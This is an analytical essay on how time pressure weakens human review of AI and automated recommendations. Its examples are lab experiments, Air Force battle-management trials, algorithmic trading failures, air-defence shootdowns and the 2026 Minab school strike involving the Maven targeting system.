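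The West Point cadets committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably made the advice easier to resist. In the Maven Smart System, an analyst sees the yellow box around a suspected launcher at the same time as the picture, which is closer to the setup in which the timer had its largest effect.

A longer deadline can have a similar effect. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 experienced programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers recorded each programmer's steps and used a language model to estimate how many the same work would have taken without AI. By this estimate, AI saved the one-hour group 45% of the steps and the four-hour group 31%. The one-hour group also used the AI's output directly more often and went back and forth with it less.

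In one study, programmers who relied more on AI generally understood their finished code less well. Some were exceptions because they used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar task. The finding matters for planning staff, whose deadlines are usually hours away. An officer who lets software write most of a strike plan may meet the deadline but find it harder to spot what has gone wrong when circumstances change.

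Asking an AI to explain itself may not make its advice faster to check. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people follow its predictions more often, but much of the increase came in cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People who received the most persuasive explanations also took much longer to answer without making better decisions, which is a serious drawback for a reviewer with a deadline.

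### Whether hurry can help

Time pressure could improve decisions if it stopped people from rejecting good advice. In the earlier example, an analyst with 10 seconds would be right 78% of the time alone and 90% of the time by following the AI. An analyst who distrusts the AI might accept its advice only when there is no time to question it, and would then do better in a rush.

None of these experiments found such a gain. The closest result was that good advice reduced the harm from hurrying. In the alien experiment, the timer lowered people's scores by 15 percentage points without an AI and by only three with one. That is a strong argument for giving advice to people when an opponent forces them to hurry. But people with the AI still did slightly better when they had more time, so the result is only a weak argument for making them hurry.

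### Military plans by people and machines

The US Air Force has compared people with software in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, in summer 2025, software recommended the best available weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), it made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it, with about the same accuracy.

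Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. That is about 300 options per problem, and a person reviewing all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though its developers could have raised this to more than 90% with a single adjustment. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 options for a problem would be invalid. Commanders would need the software to rank or filter the options, and their choice would depend on how well it did so.

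In the third trial, in September 2025, people and machines drew up courses of action, such as a plan for an air strike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The machines could produce plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

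In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, explained why the people had done so badly. The organisers had deliberately put them under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most were experienced in air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. All of them had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including data on the performance of various missiles and jammers, and many forgot or misremembered details when they needed them, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget."

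The best tool's developers had already reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The time of under a minute does not include that preparation. The trial used unclassified data, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Breaking Defense reported that experimental planning software made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

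The trial showed that software can be faster and more reliable than trained people on a complicated, unfamiliar problem when its data are in good order, but not whether a hurried officer would notice the 3% of plans that were not viable. To find out, the Air Force would have to give officers different amounts of time to review a mix of viable and faulty plans, and count how many faulty ones they approved.

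Later trials have put people and software together. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager in a May 2026 trial, said that a tool let the team complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one officer's estimate of throughput, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), which quotes it, reports that the data were still being analyzed. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes another trial, in which the tools freed some of the operators' attention, but gives no figures for speed or for the quality of the plans.

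### People in charge of trading robots

Traders supervise software more loosely than targeting officers do, since they choose a strategy and then watch it run. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in charge of trading robots*, recreated this in a laboratory market with students in Melbourne, who could trade by hand, launch simple trading robots or do both. In some sessions they could stop and replace a robot at any time, in others they could not stop it, and in a third kind they also paid a penalty if they took too long to launch one.

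The students traded an asset whose true value they could work out from the payments it was expected to make. Prices in such markets often rise far above that value and then collapse. The researchers expected robots to make these bubbles smaller, because someone who has to choose a strategy in advance should think more carefully about it. But they thought the penalty for delay might spoil this effect by making people rush their choice.

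Bubbles were as large and as frequent with trading robots as without them, even in sessions where people could switch the robots off. Early in the experiment, the robots also brought more sudden crashes and surges, and a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Between two thirds and four fifths of all trades involved a robot. The off switch did not guarantee sensible prices, because owners must notice that something is wrong before they stop a robot, and many people don't notice this during a bubble.

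Students who traded by hand while running robots earned more than the others. Staying involved may have helped them follow the market, and examining some targets without software might help an officer in the same way. But the students chose how to trade, so perhaps the better traders chose to do both.

Laboratory markets can also make robots look better than they are. The UK Government's *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, an older review, suggests that robots may have beaten human traders in earlier experiments partly because the design was artificial. In its own experiments, orders entered the market gradually, as they do in real markets.

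### What gets past a reviewer

Shorter reviews can let more mistakes through. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If a careful reviewer spends five minutes on each and catches 80% of the wrong ones, 10 get through. If a hurried reviewer spends one minute on each and catches 50%, 25 get through. Both catch rates are assumptions, not measurements.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
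|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Caught | 40 | 25 |
| Approved by mistake | 10 | 25 |
| Total review time | 83 hours | 17 hours |

Hurrying saves 66 hours and lets through 15 more mistakes. If people instead followed wrong advice as often as Swaroop and colleagues' participants followed poor advice when it came first, about 20 mistakes would get through without a timer and 30 with one. Those participants were solving puzzles about aliens, so these numbers are no better than the first ones as a forecast for targeting.

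A headquarters may use the 66 hours saved to review more recommendations. The hurried reviewer then gets through 5,000 in the same 83 hours. Of these, 250 are wrong, and the reviewer approves 125 of them. The headquarters therefore approves 12.5 times as many mistakes while handling five times as many recommendations.

More accurate software would help, though perhaps less than expected. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of those 50 mistakes lets ten through. If better software cuts the error rate to 1%, but the reviewer becomes complacent and catches only 20% of the ten mistakes, eight still get through.

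The example leaves out correct recommendations that a reviewer rejects. It also assumes that checking can reveal the mistake, as did the earlier calculation for a five-minute check.

### From the laboratory to trained teams

None of these experiments tested staff at US Central Command using Maven, or any other targeting team at war. Time pressure probably makes such teams rely more on an AI too, though the size of the effect is much less certain. It had that effect on both pathology experts and members of the public, and checking an AI's advice takes time and effort in military work as well.

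Trained teams have some advantages. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. A targeting team can also ask for another sensor or a second opinion, while most of the experiments tested one person at one screen. But a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a target may treat that approval as advice too.

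Laboratory results may overstate how many rare errors people would catch, because participants met bad advice often enough to stay wary. About half of the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, and 40% of the AI's recommendations in the alien experiment were wrong or second-best. Someone who has just approved 200 good recommendations has less reason to examine the next one closely.

Training also helps most with the tasks people have practiced. The planners in the third DASH trial were military professionals, yet fewer than half of their plans were viable when the problems were unfamiliar. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a heart patient under high stress. They still completed the well-rehearsed steps on their checklist, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the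 case got worse. A hurried targeting team might likewise remember to check the no-strike list but forget to tell the next shift that the satellite picture was two days old.

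## Failures at machine speed in markets and air defence

The people in those experiments could finish each decision before it had any consequences. In several real failures, either software had done most of the damage before anyone understood the problem, or a crew had about a minute to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an enemy. The software in the main cases below followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so these cases are evidence about speed and supervision more than about AI.

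### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly investigated the fall. Their account is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of its summary.

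Traders were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Mini futures on the S&P 500 index had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had used several algorithms and some manual trading, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it used one algorithm, which sold them in 20 minutes. The algorithm's only instruction was to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

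High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so they soon began selling them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. A simple equation, which is an illustration and not part of the regulators' analysis, shows how strong this feedback could become. Let S be the number of contracts the algorithm sells in a minute, B the volume that has nothing to do with its sales, and m the number of trades each contract it sells leads to, counting the first. Then

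next minute's S = 0.09 × (B + m × S)

and sales settle at

S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m)

Suppose B is 20,000. If each contract changes hands once, the algorithm's sales settle at about 2,000 contracts a minute. If each changes hands five times, they settle at about 3,300, and if ten times, at 18,000. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, sales grow every minute.

The fastest part of the fall began at 2:45:13. In the next 14 seconds, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Offers to buy fell to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

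At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computer automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose. Computers can send new offers to buy within five seconds, though a person could hardly read a headline in that time. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, afterwards urged regulators to require similar pauses in the share markets.

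The fund's algorithm was only part of the cause. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, at some 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, at around 7,000 a minute. Prices recovered during the faster selling because other traders were willing to buy again. The algorithm also accounted for less than half of the more than 80,000 contracts that longer-term investors sold, net of their purchases, during the fall. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that day that he meant to cancel, which would have made selling pressure look greater than it was.

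### When caution removed the buyers

Individual shares did not recover as soon as futures did. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp move so that people could assess the situation. At about 2:45, many of these systems paused at once. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much their firm could lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

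Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses left some shares with hardly any buyers just as falling prices triggered small investors' automatic sell orders. Computers matched these orders with placeholder quotes, which firms post far from the real price to meet a formal duty to quote. Some shares sold for a cent, and some buyers paid $100,000 for a share.

By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to normal. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss, because a 50% difference was too small to qualify. But more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

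### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The 2010 crash came from algorithms that mostly did what their owners intended. On 1 August 2012, by contrast, faulty software caused a loss of more than $460 million at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

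Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On 27 July technicians began installing it in stages on eight servers, but one technician missed a server, and no one else checked the work.

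At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally read such messages. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but nobody had connected that information to the program sending the new ones.

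Senior staff soon saw a huge position growing in an account meant for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show it, raise an alarm or stop any orders. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Other kinds of trades ended up in the same account, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position had come from.

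Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then ran Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. Its system had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, an average of almost 1,500 a second. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion that it had to buy back. In 37 of the companies, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

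Those positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. Growth was probably slower in the first minutes, but an automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would still have acted within about a second. A person who took one minute to notice the problem and press a stop button would have let through roughly $150 million more in positions. Only software could have kept Knight's loss small, although faster staff could have reduced it a great deal.

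A second technician could have compared the eight servers quickly, and the SEC concluded that a simple written double-check could have prevented the event. Knight had also ignored a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after trading on test data left over from a weekend exercise. It fixed that fault without asking what else could send wrong orders. Less than a year after the August loss, Knight merged with another trading firm.

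### Market shocks in 2025

Two events in 2025 resemble parts of the 2010 crash. On 7 April a false headline reported that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. US share prices jumped, then fell back within the hour after the White House denied it. Many traders had traded on the same headline before anyone checked it. Software that reads headlines was probably involved, but so were people, and television presenters repeated the claim on air.

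On 10 October, after Trump threatened further tariffs on China, cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Many traders had borrowed to buy, and exchanges automatically sell such traders' holdings when their collateral falls too low. Each forced sale lowers the price and can trigger the next, much as each trade in 2010 prompted the fund's algorithm to sell more. By a widely quoted count, exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions in a day. Fixed formulas are enough to explain both events without AI. If many firms come to rely on similar AI models, however, they could all get the same wrong reading of a headline.

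### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

An air-defence crew can't pause an approaching aircraft the way an exchange can pause trading for five seconds. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded sensor data and the crew's actions second by second. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used these recordings to reconstruct the seven minutes from detection to the decision to fire.

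The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 40 | The crew picks up a brief military identification signal and reports an F-14; radio warnings go unanswered |
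| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Captain Rogers holds fire; the aircraft is climbing through 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | 15–16 | Another US ship sends the last warning; soon afterwards a sailor reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 9–10 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

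The F-14 report probably began with a setting that an operator had to change by hand. The equipment that reads identification signals reads them from a chosen distance and does not follow a moving aircraft. The operator had pointed it at the Bandar Abbas area, and the brief signal it picked up may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The airliner was sending a civilian code throughout.

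The altitude error is harder to explain. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily, but a petty officer, who was reportedly shouting by the end, repeatedly said it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously rejects information that doesn't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats was directly in front of a console showing the correct altitude, but passed the reports on without checking them. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that couldn't show altitude in real time.

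Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the investigation contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew misread correct data, which is not algorithm aversion and calls for a different remedy. Crowe suggested that the large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

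Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft that was flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. Both men concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably, but the armed forces were judging one of their own captains. Their account of the altitude is more credible than that conclusion, because the ship's own recordings contradict its crew.

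Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before firing and had less than a minute for the final decision. Waiting longer could have been fatal if the aircraft had been attacking, and Iraq had hit another US warship, the Stark, by mistake the year before. But a glance at the nearby console would have taken a second or two. Rogers had also gained nearly two minutes by holding fire at 20 miles, and nobody compared the spoken reports with the data in that time, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it to check.

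### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had misclassified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. A US pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an Iraqi battery.

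A Patriot battery shot down a Tornado whose crew were returning from a mission. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the battery had followed its procedures and fired in perceived self-defence.

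The board also criticised the wider system. The equipment for telling friend from foe had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and nobody had fixed it. Batteries had poor links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense against a barrage of missiles, when there is no time to examine each one. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at places the batteries were defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

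With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a tiny error rate matters. Shooting at two of 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. But if the batteries engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18% of their engagements were against their own side. Someone who knew only the one-in-20,000 figure would have good reason to trust the software, but would badly underestimate the chance that a particular alarm was false.

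An operator of a mostly automatic system has little to do except stop it from firing. To use that veto sensibly, the operator needs a reason from outside the system to think the software is wrong, such as data from another radar or a call to headquarters. A crew with a weak link to headquarters and a minute to decide may have no such source. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also cautioned that it often had too little data to establish exactly why each incident happened. The same automation also protected people, since all nine missile engagements succeeded or probably succeeded.

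### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at US positions in Iraq, and its forces expected a counterattack.

According to Iran's final report, quoted by Sawt Beirut, the air defence unit had moved without realigning its direction system, so an aircraft flying west from the airport looked like one approaching Tehran from the southwest. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) found a misalignment plausible. An error of 105 degrees would have made the airliner seem to come from the direction of Iraq.

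The Iranian air defence operator who shot down a Ukrainian passenger plane had reported the target to the command centre and got no answer. Iranian procedure required an order before firing, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), but the operator fired without one. Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021) reports that Iran's civil aviation body blamed the operator's mistake.

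The Canadian investigators had no evidence against the claim that the operator lacked permission to fire, but they rejected the idea that one person's error explained the disaster. The misalignment had gone uncorrected for six hours. Senior officials had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport, kept the airspace open and given airlines no warning. Their only precaution was to require military permission for each take-off. Canada had no access to the site or the witnesses and had lost many citizens, but Iran was investigating its own forces and published little evidence for its account.

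The operator may have felt there was no time to wait for an answer, but the officials had hours to close the airspace. If they had closed it, the operator would not have had to tell airliners from missiles. Requiring human approval did not help, because the person who could give it didn't reply and the system let the operator fire anyway.

Similar mistakes have happened since. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea while the fleet was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces. Both crew members ejected and survived. Three days later an Azerbaijan Airlines plane crashed in Kazakhstan after trying to land at Grozny in Russia, killing 38 people. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles, fired during a Ukrainian drone attack, had exploded near the plane. Neither case has been publicly traced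 to AI.

### Where there was still time

The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when each step sets off the next so quickly that nobody can intervene. The last moments of all these failures fit that description, though people usually had more time earlier on.

| Case | At the end | Earlier opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of 2010 | A further 1.7% fall in about 15 seconds | The fund could have set a price or time limit before it began selling |
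| Knight Capital | Almost 1,500 trades a second | Staff had 89 minutes to read the first e-mail before the market opened |
| USS Vincennes | Less than a minute | The correct altitude was on a console for most of the seven minutes |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 60 seconds | Training exercises had exposed the identification problem before the war |
| Flight 752 | No answer from command | The unit had six hours to correct its alignment |

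This comparison is made in hindsight, which makes the important warnings easier to pick out. Knight's staff received many automatic messages that didn't matter, and the Patriot's identification problem was one of many defects that needed funding to fix. An alert is useful only if the person who gets it can tell that it is unusual and has the authority to act on it. Even so, in most of these cases one more check beforehand, when no opponent was setting the deadline, would have helped more than a faster reaction in the final seconds.

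### Could there be a flash war?

Some analysts fear that opposing armed forces could set off a military version of the 2010 flash crash. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon, popularized the idea of a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a similar argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017.

Suppose two countries send armed drones to patrol a disputed sea, each programmed to fire back if attacked. One drone mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires. The other side's drones fire back, and the fighting escalates before a commander on either side knows what started it. Each country may have tested its own drones thoroughly, but neither could test them against the other's secret software. Trading firms have the same problem with their rivals' algorithms, but a stock exchange can pause trading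 and cancel the worst trades. Two countries at war have no equivalent authority to stop the fighting, and a missile strike can't be reversed.

Critics reply that weapons differ from orders in ways that should slow such a spiral. A trading firm can send a million orders at almost no cost, but a drone that has fired its missiles must return for more. This limit may stop a spiral only after many missiles have been fired. In a hypothetical exchange, each side has 30 missiles and answers every volley with one twice as large. The volleys grow from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The next should be 32, but the side whose turn it is has only 20 left. If it fires all 20, the two sides will have fired 51 missiles.

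If the weapons are cruise missiles that take 20 minutes to arrive, the sixth volley comes 100 minutes after the first, and leaders have time to telephone each other. If they are drones close together and each exchange takes 10 seconds, the sixth volley comes after 50 seconds. Limited stocks end the fighting in both cases, but in the second case only after a battle that nobody ordered. Leaders would then have hours or days to decide whether to go to war, probably with poor information and under pressure to retaliate.

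The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which travel at network speed and don't use up missiles. It also doesn't cover a false warning that persuades people to strike, since this can happen without machines firing at each other.

There is little historical evidence either way. No flash war has happened, even after the Vincennes and Flight 752 disasters, and Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq about two weeks after losing Flight 655. But these incidents did not test the argument, because an airliner can't fire back and the other side had no automated force waiting to respond. The closest thing to a test is a wargame that RAND published in 2020, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players in a game risk nothing by escalating, so real leaders might be more careful. They might also keep their drones further apart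 or forbid them to return fire without permission, but they might then lose some drones to an enemy that had not taken the same precautions.

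## The Minab school strike: a fixed target and a hurried review

The captain of the Vincennes had less than a minute for his final decision, but the officers who prepared the opening of the Iran war had days, and many of their targets were buildings. One was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which US records still listed as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

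Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* provides the timeline of the morning. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, school staff called parents and asked them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. One father drove away with his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

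A UN fact-finding mission puts the strike between 10:30 and 11:30. It counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, according to its report, which the advocacy site YAC News quotes at length in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

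### What the accounts rest on

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and most of what outsiders know about the targeting comes from anonymous officials.

Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), came closest to the Pentagon's own inquiry. Officials who took part in the inquiry described its findings to Bloomberg, blaming an accumulation of small errors and missed opportunities rather than a single catastrophic decision. They withheld some details, and nobody outside the Pentagon can yet compare their account with the report.

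Cohen writes for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

AP's reporting is strongest on the victims and the morning of the strike. Its account of what happened inside the military relies largely on one US official, who confirmed that an analyst had recognised the school years earlier and that other staff never learned of it.

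The UN mission published its report on 17 September. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the mission judged that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and it called the conduct reckless and worse than negligence. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department both rejected it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

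The mission attributed the strike to the United States partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawks, and partly because of press reports based on leaks about the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry. Its report is therefore good evidence of what hit the school, but weaker evidence of why the school was hit, since some of the report relies on the same leaks.

Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says that, according to the mission, US forces were relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits poorly with the accounts of the officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN, who described an old record of a base and did not mention targeting a person. If the mission is right about the intelligence, planners had a reason to hurry that is missing from the other accounts, since the commander could have left before the strike.

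### The unpublished inquiry

According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report. Lawmakers say that the general who ran the inquiry, an officer from outside US Central Command, submitted a first version in April. Central Command has held it since. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released the report by early December. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* concerns a different report, on an attack that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait.

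A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the Minab report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring the report finished. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

The delay may also cause practical harm. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant intelligence in depth. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to the inquiry's interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual review. After a drone strike killed ten civilians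 in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### The number of dead

Gulf News reports Iranian state media's toll as 168 people, most of them children, while Straight Arrow News reports it as at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a London research group, as AP reports | 157 named; 157 to 168 in all | 123 named |
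| Local authorities, as MyJoyOnline reports | At least 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International, as Straight Arrow News reports | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, first version | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, second version | At least 182 | At least 168 |

Airwars has the best-documented figure, because it spent months establishing the names of the dead. Its list includes 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school and five were parents. Its upper estimate of 168 deaths matches state media's lower total, so the second version probably began when somebody mistook 168 deaths for 168 children.

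### How the record went out of date

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg found that the dividing walls were apparently complete by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

The school was only partly separated from the base. AP reports that it stood inside the outer wall of the Guard compound, fenced off from the rest, and that some of its pupils were the children of officers at the base. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The UN mission found no sign that anyone used the school itself for military purposes.

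At least one US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The note went into a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database that target planners use, so the target's record there still listed it as a military site.

The main database also had known gaps. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of a CNN report of 7 July, much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. The platform for developing targets alerted staff to old records that needed to be verified again. Analysts could not update everything before the war began, so they started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left many fixed sites unverified.

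That order of work makes sense if the question is where a target is. A launcher's position may be useless within the hour, and a building's is good for decades. But a target record also states what a building is for, and that can change while the building stays put. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a military building passes into civilian use once every 200 years on average. The chance that this has happened to a particular building since someone last checked it, *t* years ago, is

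1 − e^(−t/200)

After a month the chance is about 0.04%, so a list of 1,000 such buildings would probably contain no mistakes of this kind. After ten years the chance is 4.9%, and the list would contain about 49 mistakes. A long, old list can therefore contain many changed buildings even when the change is too rare for an analyst to expect it in any given record.

### The reviews the target passed

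In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express, summarising the investigation, reported that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with the other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours drawing up such lists and judging how each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes.

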